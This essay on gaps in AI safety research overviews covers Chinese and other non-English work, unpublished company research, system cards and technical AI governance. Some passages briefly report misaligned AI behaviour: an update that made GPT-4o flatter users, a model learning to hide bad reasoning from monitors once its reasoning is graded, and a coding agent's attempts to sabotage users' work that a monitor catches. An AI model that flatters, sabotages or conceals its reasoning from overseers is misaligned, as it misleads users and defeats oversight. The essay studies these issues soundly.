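Compilers who start from known safety organisations have a related problem because, according to ChinaTalk, none of China's largest safety institutions works mainly on safety. ChinaTalk also says that these institutions are all government bodies or government-backed. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to a safety organisation, with a dedicated safety programme and about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also builds a family of general-purpose models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial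 Intelligence trains models too.

Funders' names are an even less useful guide to Chinese work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, checked about 2,300 safety papers for links to safety organisations and funders, and verified links for only about 600, so a compiler who followed only those organisations and funders would miss roughly three-quarters of the papers. The post found 120 papers that credited Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Chinese groups are less likely to have such a credit, because Chinese law requires overseas nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of public-security authorities.

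### Concordia's counts

In its spring 2024 report, Concordia counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. It included preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. The papers had to study "frontier" models, mainly large models or models for scientific research. Concordia sorted them into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes misuse, watermarks and the detection of deepfakes.

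Concordia acknowledges that the frontier rule excludes many papers about smaller models. It gives this as one reason its count includes little interpretability research, since researchers in that area often study small models, which are easier to analyze. The rule can also make growth look faster. If a robustness group switches from a small image classifier to a large language model, its papers begin to count even if its research questions haven't changed.

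Concordia listed a group as key if the same member was one of the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Authors in those positions usually supervise the research. Eleven groups qualified, two fewer than in October 2023, but Concordia had made the criterion stricter and thought that more Chinese groups had become interested in safety. Most of the eleven were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

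Research is hard to assign to a country. The list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance, whose safety papers came from researchers in the United States. ETO assigns an article to the country of each author's organisation, so a Chinese student at Stanford counts for the United States.

Concordia released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* in July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The April 2026 figure is nearly four times the monthly average from spring 2024. But the 2025 and 2026 figures each cover a single month, and submissions bunch around conference deadlines. The comparison with 2024 also assumes that Concordia applied much the same rules in both years, even though the models had changed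 greatly.

The counts still allow a rough check of the coverage of the *Shallow review*, which spans December 2024 to November 2025. If June 2025 was typical, Chinese groups produced about 430 frontier-safety papers in a year. Arb Research kept about 700 links worldwide, so including all of these papers would have taken up around 60% of its review. Some of the 430 would fall outside the review's definition, since Concordia counts work on misuse and watermarks. But alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's 2024 collection, so the definition is unlikely to exclude most of them. A small number of Chinese papers in the review would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese researchers do little safety work.

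Concordia's two averages for 2023 and 2024 imply about 130 papers in 13 months, while the average in ETO's Almanac is more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year, roughly nine times that rate. ETO's definition is much broader and isn't limited to frontier models. A news story could present either figure as the amount of "Chinese AI safety research".

### The United States and China in the Almanac

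ETO's current figures cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The United States has 11,829 and China has 6,772. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China over that period. Of the 10% of articles with the most citations in each year, 30% have American authors and 16% have Chinese authors.

At first sight, the American share has collapsed since the first edition of these figures:

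| Years covered | All safety articles | US share | China's share | US share, highly cited | China's share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The table mixes real change with changes in the data. In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO's 30% was about 13,500 American articles. The next edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, and the American total fell by about 1,700. If the data had otherwise stayed the same, American organisations would have had to publish 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. That is very hard to believe, because ETO also reports that their output rose by two-thirds between 2019 and 2024.

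ETO had rebuilt its data in the meantime. Its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. It also removed Web of Science, losing about 7% of its publications, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

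The denominator is also a problem, because it nearly doubled between the first edition and the current one and includes articles, probably many, with no information about the authors' countries. The ten leading countries together have at most 31,796 articles, and fewer if some articles have authors from more than one of them. Japan is tenth with 931, so no country outside the top ten has more than that. For every remaining article to have a country, at least 25 more countries would each need nearly as many articles as Japan. If the share of articles without a country has grown, that alone would have lowered every country's share, even with no change in who does the research.

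A comparison within the current edition is safer because it uses one version of the data. All the other countries in the top ten grew faster than the United States, so the American share of that group's output did fall. The six-year totals also don't show how quickly China narrowed the gap. Assuming steady growth in both countries, the United States would have published about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, and China about 460 and 2,100. The American lead would have shrunk from more than three to one to about 1.2 to one. These yearly figures are estimates, and ETO's data for recent years may be incomplete.

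The difference between the United States and China in highly cited safety articles comes almost entirely from the number of articles each produces. About 13.9% of American safety articles are highly cited, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones. Tsinghua University has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. But American articles have more citations on average, 48 compared with 36 for Chinese articles.

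Chinese authors are still less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. For 2017–2022, ETO found Chinese authors on 25% of all AI articles and American authors on 18%, while for safety the figures were 12% and 40%. The newer data are similar, with Chinese authors on 19% of articles about autonomy, which includes self-driving technology, and 15% of articles about AI in medicine, but 12% of safety articles. The percentages don't show whether Chinese researchers are less interested in safety, publish more of it in Chinese, or describe it in terms that the classifier doesn't recognise.

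### Japan, South Korea, India, Africa and Latin America

Much less is known about safety research in other countries where people often publish in languages other than English. Japan ranks tenth in the Almanac for all safety articles, with 931, but isn't in the top ten for highly cited ones. South Korea is outside the top ten for all safety articles, so it has at most 931, but it ranks tenth for highly cited ones, with 99. At least 10.6% of its articles are therefore highly cited.

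India has 2,327 articles, and its annual output grew by 1,481% from 2019 to 2024, far more than that of any other country in the top ten. If growth was steady, output rose from about 65 articles a year to about 1,000. Indian articles average only 13 citations each, partly because many are recent. But ETO selects highly cited articles separately for each year, which removes most of the effect of age, and only about 4% of India's qualify. Language is unlikely to explain India's underrepresentation in overviews, since these articles all have English titles or abstracts. A compiler who relies on citations or famous laboratories will find few of them.

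No African or Latin American country is in either top ten, though each could still have up to 931 articles in ETO's English-language data. Figures for AI as a whole suggest the cause isn't specific to safety. The news site iAfrica reports that North Africa and the Middle East produced 4.27% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 26.42% for East Asia and the Pacific.

Overviews could also miss work from these regions because of how they define safety. Someone in Nairobi who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili may call the project health research or language technology. ETO might count it if it has an English abstract, but Arb Research's search phrases wouldn't find it unless the author used them. Overviews could miss a Brazilian study of biased welfare software because it is in Portuguese, and there is also a dispute over whether ethics research belongs.

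### National nominees in the international reports

Bengio and colleagues rely on an advisory panel of national nominees to broaden the *International AI Safety Report*. The nominating countries include China, Japan, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Panel members advise Bengio, who chairs the report, on its content, but they give only technical feedback and don't endorse any policy.

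A nominee who reads Japanese or Portuguese can point out research that the writers would never have found. But governments may choose people for their standing or their knowledge of policy, and one person can't know everything published in a country. The panel also comments on a draft that others have written from sources they already know. A better measure of coverage would be the languages of the cited works and the countries where their authors work.

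The Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting of people from 11 countries, so who attended mattered more than government nominations. Safety researchers can bring more direct knowledge of current work than official nominees, but countries without well-known laboratories are less likely to have someone attend.

Although neither method guarantees that foreign research is included, both make it harder to mistake the research of one country, or of a few friendly ones, for the whole field. Arb Research's expert readers could do the same for the *Shallow review* if some of them read Chinese and knew the groups on Concordia's list.

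### Whether the important work appears in English anyway

A compiler who reads only English probably misses few valuable technical papers, because ambitious researchers everywhere want an international audience. Eight of Concordia's 11 key groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Such researchers have strong reasons to publish in English. Chinese safety articles in the Almanac are also about as likely as American ones to be highly cited.

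Both kinds of evidence favor English-language research, however, because the awards are from international conferences and citation indexes cover English research better than Chinese research. A Chinese-language paper that changed how Chinese companies test their models could have few citations in ETO's database, or might not be there at all. These measures therefore can't establish that Chinese-language work is unimportant.

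A direct test would be to have bilingual researchers read a few hundred randomly chosen Chinese-language articles on 人工智能安全. They would judge whether each article meets the overview's definition of safety and, if it does, whether there is an English version or an English paper with much the same result. If nearly all the relevant articles had an English equivalent, the defence would hold for journals. ETO has had trouble accessing Chinese data, which makes a large-scale test difficult, but a small sample should be possible.

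The argument is much weaker for standards, official tests and think-tank reports. Their authors write for Chinese companies and officials, who don't need an English version, but may still follow foreign work closely. The CAICT report that Ding translated cites a German laboratory's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of vulnerabilities in language models and Stanford's AI Index. Chinese institutions can therefore know a good deal about English-language research even when the researchers who produce it take no account of Chinese work.

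Some information isn't available in any language. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31 models, just nine of which had results by the time of release. The firm counted specific results for a named model, so a general account of safety measures, such as the one *AI Safety in China* describes from Alibaba, might not qualify. The companies may have run more tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies.

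Compilers of an overview of technical papers would probably find more missing work by learning which Chinese groups to follow than by translating Chinese journals. Concordia's database is an easy place to start because it names the groups and lists their papers. If an overview includes standards or national testing programmes, there is no good substitute for someone who reads Chinese.

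## Unpublished safety work inside AI companies

AI companies employ people who work on safety and publish little or nothing about it. One might build a monitoring tool and describe it only in an internal memo, and another might spend six months on a training method that doesn't work. Neither has much reason to write a paper. The *Shallow review* uses only public information and says this leaves it "off by some additional unknown factor".

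Companies have stronger reasons to keep safety research private on some topics than on others, so overviews probably get the proportions between topics wrong as well as the total. If companies published half of their research on every topic, overviews would show only half of that work but in the right proportions, which would do little harm.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group. They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. Each paper had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of them. They searched the websites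 by hand and used a program to search arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title. They then assigned each of the 80 papers to the topic it fitted best.

| Topic | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
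| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Little change |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little change |
| Control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) | 0 | Some increase |

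The number of papers found depends a good deal on the search. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* page gives a total of 61, which predates the team's discovery that faulty code had left some papers out. Stein-Perlman (2024), sharing the study on LessWrong in the post *IAPS*, called paper counts crude because they ignore quality and can miss valuable work in other forms. In the comments, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said that the dataset missed about half of his company's output on mechanistic interpretability. Some of the missing papers had no keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. He also pointed to blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which were counted because Anthropic's website listed them as papers and the IAPS team had let each company decide what a paper was.

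The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also partly an effect of the search. DeepMind had published "Melting Pot", a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among AI agents, and had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent". Delaney and colleagues described this work, but it didn't meet their rule for inclusion.

The paper leaves unpublished research out of its count and calls this a potentially significant limitation. To compensate, it bases the expectations in the table on how much each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare the company for regulation or make its products more useful. This is a sensible way to guess where unpublished work might be, but it can't show that the work exists.

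Two of the expectations can now be roughly checked. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), all three companies take part in mentoring programmes for outside researchers that cover control and model organisms. That fits the forecast for control but counts somewhat against the one for model organisms. Conference papers alone would give a different impression, since *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found just nine papers on control and five on model organisms among 2,328 safety papers.

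### Later counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a successor. It reuses the IAPS data, adds Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and extends the coverage to March 2025. It also defines safety more broadly, to include research on products already in use. It counts 383 company papers and 795 university papers on safety and reliability.

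They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems, because only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. But they found those papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and they also say that companies collect exhaustive records of how people use their products and rarely release them. A search of published papers can't distinguish a company that studies those records without publishing from one that ignores them. The 4% figure is evidence of a gap in public knowledge, which is itself a problem, but it doesn't show what the companies study.

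Datasets of research can omit even famous public work. Strauss and colleagues note that theirs seems to lack OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The dataset records only 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total.

Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. Finke used a language model to classify them by title. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. A reader then listed more than a dozen safety posts from Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had apparently not searched. The fall may therefore only reflect a change in where Anthropic publishes.

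Another reader thought no one could answer Finke's question from public data, because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 capabilities projects and 20 safety projects, and publishes ten of each. Safety would be half of its publications but only a sixth of its projects. Counting only publications can therefore overstate a company's commitment to safety as well as understate it.

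### Why companies withhold safety work

If a company publishes safety research that also improves products, a competitor could copy the method. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to do more research on honesty but not necessarily to publish it.

The evidence that companies hold back for this reason is suggestive. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a news report that the company might be publishing less for competitive reasons, but they also mention that it went from being a pure research laboratory to developing Gemini, a commercial product, which could also explain the fall. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get permission to publish, though this is hearsay from an unknown number of people.

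Security is a better reason, from the public's point of view, to keep research private. A paper that explains how a company blocks jailbreaks may help people get around the block. Delaney and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some robustness research is safer to keep private. This could change the ranking of topics in their own data. Suppose, for illustration, that the companies published 80% of their interpretability projects and 40% of their robustness projects. The 19 interpretability papers would then represent about 24 projects and the 10 robustness papers 25, so interpretability would look almost twice as large as robustness when the two were nearly equal. Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages.

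Lawyers may also worry about some research. If a company builds a deceptive model to study deception, it can no longer say that it didn't know about the danger, and a court may be more likely to find it negligent after an accident. The research could also alarm the public or encourage new regulation. Sometimes work goes unpublished simply because a paper takes weeks to write. This is probably most common for failed methods, which take as long to write up and bring less credit.

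Nearly all of this is reasoning about incentives, and companies seldom explain a particular decision. One exception is the Chinese developer Z.ai. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very general AI safe and controllable but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and much about the solutions was still uncertain.

### Why they publish anyway

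According to Delaney and colleagues, a good reputation for safety should help a company attract staff and customers. Strauss and colleagues credit alignment research with helping to bring Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence, which is consistent with the argument about attracting staff. Neither team measured whether publishing brings in more applicants.

The evidence for regulation is somewhat better. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will watch for and what it will do about them. But the law isn't the only cause. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four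 more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one.

Companies that publish to build their reputation gain more from reporting a safeguard that works than one that fails. Overview writers can therefore expect companies' published research to be more encouraging than their unpublished research, though there are exceptions.

### System cards, incident reports and one survey

Some safety methods now appear first in system cards, the documents that companies release with models to describe their tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Older tests scored a single reply in a fixed dialogue, but in the new ones a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, as real ones do. Strauss and colleagues had found no company paper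 on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. They excluded system cards, so they would have left out this work even if it had been released in time.

Companies also report their own mistakes. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. Overseers read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave the bad parts out. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A paper might have tested the general danger, but it wouldn't normally disclose that the company had made the mistake in its own products.

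The Future of Life Institute grades companies on documents like these and on a survey. The answers in its July 2026 edition include details that research papers seldom have:

- Z.ai said that within the past year it had tested a rapid return to an earlier model, including for internal use, and had held a live emergency drill.
- OpenAI described on-call staff and thresholds for escalating an incident. It had used its ability to withdraw a model in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.
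- OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become. It considered tests of a "helpful-only" version enough, because it doesn't release the model's weights.
- Meta was writing a procedure that would let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously, with the reports going to its Chief AI Officer, among others.

These are companies' own accounts, and a detailed answer doesn't prove good practice. Z.ai ticked all five boxes for emergency preparations but gave no supporting documents, and the Institute's reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment. OpenAI ticked none of the five and described its arrangements in its own words.

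Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they are the five with the highest overall scores. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may itself raise a company's grade, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more evidence to credit. The Institute says there is "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which didn't answer. This describes the evidence fairly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that xAI has no such team.

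The GPT-5.3 Instant tests are as much a safety method as those in many papers on evaluation, so an overview has little reason to leave them out because they appear in a system card, unless it covers only peer-reviewed work. There are still reasons to doubt that a system card counts as research. It mixes experiments with descriptions of policy and material that helps sell the product. The company also chooses which tests to report and may not describe them well enough for anyone to repeat.

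A reasonable rule is to count an experiment in a system card if the company explains the method and gives results, and to list emergency drills and reporting procedures separately as practice. The compiler should also check whether the company has published the same experiment as a paper. Counting each card as one item wouldn't work, because a card may contain one new test or a dozen.

The compiler would still depend on what companies decide to release. Stanford HAI reports that transparency about the large general-purpose models behind many AI products declined in 2025, after improving the year before. If companies put less into their documents, a list based on those documents will shrink even if the amount of safety work stays the same.

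### Interviews, staff estimates and disclosure duties

Interviews are the most direct way to learn about failed methods and unpublished tools. A researcher can say, for example, that a team tried something for half a year and gave up. But the people who agree to talk may be unusually proud or unhappy, and people who compile overviews tend to know some companies better than others. Contracts can also prevent people from talking. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from speaking badly of the company. Official surveys don't rely on personal contacts, but the company's lawyers and press office may shape the answers.

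Estimates of staff numbers, such as the one the *Shallow review* tries to make for iterative alignment, include people who never publish. They show roughly how much effort goes into a topic, but not what the staff have learned. They are also biased towards work that companies label as safety, and part-time work is hard to count.

Unlike the other two methods, laws can force reluctant companies to disclose information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies have weakened their voluntary commitments before governments have created a durable alternative. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. They also require companies to have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised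 them. These rules may prevent harm, but the information goes to officials or stays inside the company, so someone compiling an overview would rarely see it.

Strauss and colleagues propose a broader duty for high-risk uses. Companies would share privacy-protected records of what their deployed systems do. Academics would get small samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators would get the most. Companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

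Even this wouldn't reveal an abandoned training method, because the records come from products. A disclosure law gives a fuller picture of the companies and risks it covers than of others. Such a law could also discourage research if companies expect to be punished for what they find, so the protection from lawsuits matters.

The three methods have different biases, so they are more useful together. An overview could use staff estimates to gauge the amount of work, interviews to learn about failures, and required disclosures to check what companies say about their products. For a small team with two hours per topic, a few interviews are probably the best place to start.

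### When few papers mean little work

Delaney and colleagues name three topics (model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design) that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up. They say only that these topics may progress slowly without outside support. A later article by Delaney and Guest has a bolder title, *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, and says that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps. The title doesn't mention that the count covered only published research.

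A compiler who can't see internal work can safely write that a search found no company papers on a topic, with the dates and the search rule. A shortage of papers is better evidence that companies do little work on a topic when they have less reason to hide it. Companies would lose little by publishing research on safety by design, because much of it is theoretical and wouldn't improve current products. Two papers in two and a half years are therefore fairly good evidence of low effort. A shortage of papers is weaker evidence for model organisms, where the research can bring legal trouble and bad publicity, and weaker still for defences against jailbreaks.

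A topic that gets little effort at three companies may still receive support elsewhere. For example, a British government research agency is providing £59 million for one kind of safety by design, which aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit.

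## AI governance and technical governance

Few people would count a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests as technical research. A tool that inspectors use to check whether those disclosures are true is harder to classify. Engineers have to build it, but it doesn't change the model, and nobody needs it unless a rule or an agreement gives inspectors something to check.

### Where each overview puts governance

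Arb Research's *Shallow review* excludes policy and "technical policy" such as standards. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, make governance part of alignment. In their scheme, forward alignment means training a system to behave as people intend, and backward alignment means making sure the training worked in practice. Backward alignment consists of assurance (tests and other evidence about the system) and governance (rules for developing and using it).

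They argue that tests don't capture the complexity of the real world, so tests can't give full confidence in a system. They also argue that what people learn from tests and monitoring should change the requirements for the next round of training, so they see alignment as a cycle and governance as one step in it. Their chapter on governance extends well beyond machine learning to regulation, company policies, outside audits, a G20 declaration, the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and the dispute over whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training).

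A table in *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* matches each line of research with the four objectives of alignment (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality). For RLHF, it marks controllability and ethicality as main objectives and robustness as a secondary one, but for all five kinds of governance it marks all four as main objectives. Perhaps governance does serve all four equally, but it seems more likely that these categories, which were designed for training methods, don't fit governance well enough to distinguish its different kinds.

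ETO includes only some governance research. Work on measures that affect how a system performs, or what side effects it has, ordinarily counts, so an article on how hospital staff should supervise a diagnostic system would probably qualify. Public policy research is less likely to count, even if it discusses AI safety, because it is generally about giving other people incentives to build safer systems rather than about how to build them. An article on whether to tax careless developers would probably be excluded for this reason. The rule is unclear about an article that proposes a licence and also works out which tests an applicant should have to pass.

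The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers both kinds of work in one chapter on risk management. The chapter has about 15 pages on risk management practices, followed by about 12 on technical safeguards and monitoring, and ends with societal resilience. This arrangement suits the report's readers, since an official who wants to know how people manage a risk has little reason to care which profession came up with the method.

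*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the bluntest scope statement: "AI policy research is out of scope for this report." But the document has moved closer to governance since 2025. The first edition had no separate section on societal resilience, and the second added one because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The second edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which is almost as long as the four research chapters together. The companion report sets out ten principles, such as human oversight and giving each agent a traceable identity. For each principle, it describes the rules in places such as China and the EU and the technical practices companies use.

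The exclusion of policy research is narrower than it sounds. The priorities in the 2026 Singapore Consensus include hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. Other researchers call this kind of work technical AI governance.

### What technical AI governance covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the subject. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where governance means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

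Technical work can help with AI governance. Someone who tracks progress in AI video can warn officials that they may soon need rules on deepfakes. A better understanding of how a harm comes about can help officials choose between, say, a registration scheme and a disclosure rule. A reliable way for outsiders to test a company's model makes it possible to enforce a safety requirement that would otherwise depend on trusting the company.

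Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. The rows are capacities, or things that people need to be able to do, and the columns are targets, or the parts of AI development they need to do them to. The table gives one example for each combination:

| Capacity | Data | Computing power | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find illegal or harmful training data | Tell AI training from other computing | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
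| Access | Let outsiders study private datasets | Provide computers for public research | Let outsiders study closed models | Share user logs without exposing users |
| Verification | Prove which data a model learned from | Prove what a group of chips computed | Prove that a model has a stated property | Prove that an audit covers the model in use |
| Security | Stop people from extracting training data | Make chips hard to tamper with | Stop people from stealing models | Detect attacks on a running system |

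Two further capacities apply to every column. Operationalisation means turning laws and principles into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI is developing and what effects it has.

They say technical governance differs from AI safety because it doesn't aim to make AI systems safer directly, and they exclude technical work that does unless it also supports governance. This exception covers a lot of work. Their security problems include machine unlearning and models that resist harmful retraining, and they concede that security is close to safety. Delaney and colleagues counted unlearning as safety research in their survey of three AI companies. A developer could use the same unlearning method to remove knowledge of pathogens for fear of misuse, or to remove private records because a regulator ordered it. Under this definition the first use is safety and the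 second is governance, but that distinction is hard to apply to a paper that only presents the method.

### Checking how much computing power a training run used

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer under such a rule says it trained a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. If the developer actually used 50,000 chips, the total is just over 10²⁶. An inspector therefore has to establish how many chips the developer used, for how long, and for what.

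One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that can sign a statement about the code it has run. The chip can also issue a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, so the developer can keep the data private and prove later that it matches. According to Reuel and colleagues, Nvidia has built such an environment into one of its main AI chips, but it may not do everything inspectors would need. Most existing versions also don't work across many chips at once, a serious gap when a training run uses thousands.

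Without special hardware, the developer could keep a transcript of the training, with hashes of the model's weights saved at intervals and a record of how the training was going. The inspector would then check, on a computer cluster that both sides trust, whether the recorded training produces those weights. Repeating the whole run would take about as much computation as the original, so the inspector needs a check that takes less. Training also involves some randomness, so an honest developer's results might not repeat exactly.

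Both approaches work only for chips the inspector knows about. A developer could split a run between several cloud providers or use smuggled chips. To locate a chip, trusted servers could send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because many things can delay a signal.

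Even a correct total of operations may not give officials the information they want, because smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones and it isn't obvious whether the operations used to prepare training data should count. These questions are technical, but hardly anyone would ask them except to write a rule. Reuel and colleagues also warn that some of these tools could let a government monitor legitimate users of chips. They suggest that designers can limit this, for example by having the owner volunteer a proof so that no authority can watch the chips remotely.

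### Checking that users get the model that passed the audit

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot and finds it safe, and the next day the company removes a filter to make the chatbot faster. The audit report accurately describes the version that was tested, but that version is no longer in use, and users can't tell.

Reuel and colleagues describe a possible two-stage solution. First, the company loads the whole system, including any filters, onto computers with sealed environments, where the auditor examines it. The computers then produce a certificate unique to that system, and the auditor publishes the certificate in its registry. Later, each reply to a user comes with a certificate, which won't match the published one if the company has changed any part of the system.

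The scheme requires running everything in the sealed environments, which is slow and expensive. Companies also update their models more often than auditors can examine them, so harmless changes would constantly cause mismatches. Few people will compare certificates by hand, so users would need a warning as simple as the one browsers give about insecure websites. A matching certificate shows only that users have the chatbot that was audited, not that the audit was any good. For example, the certificate would still match if the auditor never tested the chatbot in Swahili.

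### Three borderline cases

Dangerous-capability evaluations, safety cases and secure data centres involve technical work that other people have to act on. The verdicts below are inferences from how each group describes its scope, and some could easily have been the opposite.

| Overview | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Safety case | Secure data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shallow review* | In, judging by its contents | Doubtful: close to a standard | Out by name |
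| Ji and colleagues | In, under assurance | In, under assurance or governance | Doubtful: at most a company policy |
| ETO | Probably in | In if it is about a system, doubtful if it is about regulation | Probably out |
| Bengio and colleagues | In | Probably in, as a risk management practice | Probably in, for the same reason |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | In, under risk assessment | Probably in, as system safety assessment | Probably in, as part of building secure systems |
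| Reuel and colleagues | In, under assessment | Probably in, under operationalisation | In, under security |

Almost every overview includes dangerous-capability evaluations, such as a test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The results can change what a company does next, though the test itself doesn't make the model safer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help with such weapons. ETO's entry is only "probably" because its list of topics refers to testing in deployment environments, whereas companies often run these tests before release.

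Ji and colleagues put tests for extreme risks under assurance, but they discuss METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 under governance, because METR is an independent evaluator. Someone who reads only the assurance chapter could therefore miss some of the best-known examples of evaluations.

A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough. Whether a paper on safety cases counts as technical safety or governance depends largely on what it contributes. If a team shows that a monitor catches nearly every attempt by a coding agent to sabotage its users' work, and builds a safety case on that result, the paper is mostly an experiment. A paper that designs a template for regulators to hand out is close to a standard, though both would have "safety case" in the title.

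The overviews disagree most about whether securing data centres counts as technical AI safety. Reuel and colleagues include the physical security of the building as well as its hardware and software, because theft can put a model beyond every rule that applied to its original developer. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, without oversight from the developer's safety team. ETO's definition is about how well a deployed system does what its developers intended, and the physical security of a data centre has little to do with that.

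### Reasons to keep governance separate

Governance work often requires different skills from other AI safety research. Reuel and colleagues match their open problems to researchers' backgrounds, and for checking training runs they list cryptography, cybersecurity, hardware and software engineering, and machine-learning theory. Someone who can judge an interpretability paper may not know whether a tamper-proof casing for chips would work. Research on treaties or liability would also require knowledge of law and economics.

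The best reply, as with ethics research, is that safety research never had a common set of skills. The argument from skills also doesn't separate all of governance from safety, because the backgrounds suggested for work on reliable evaluations are machine-learning theory and applied machine learning, which many safety researchers have. At most, differences in skill could justify leaving work on chip casings and treaties out of an overview.

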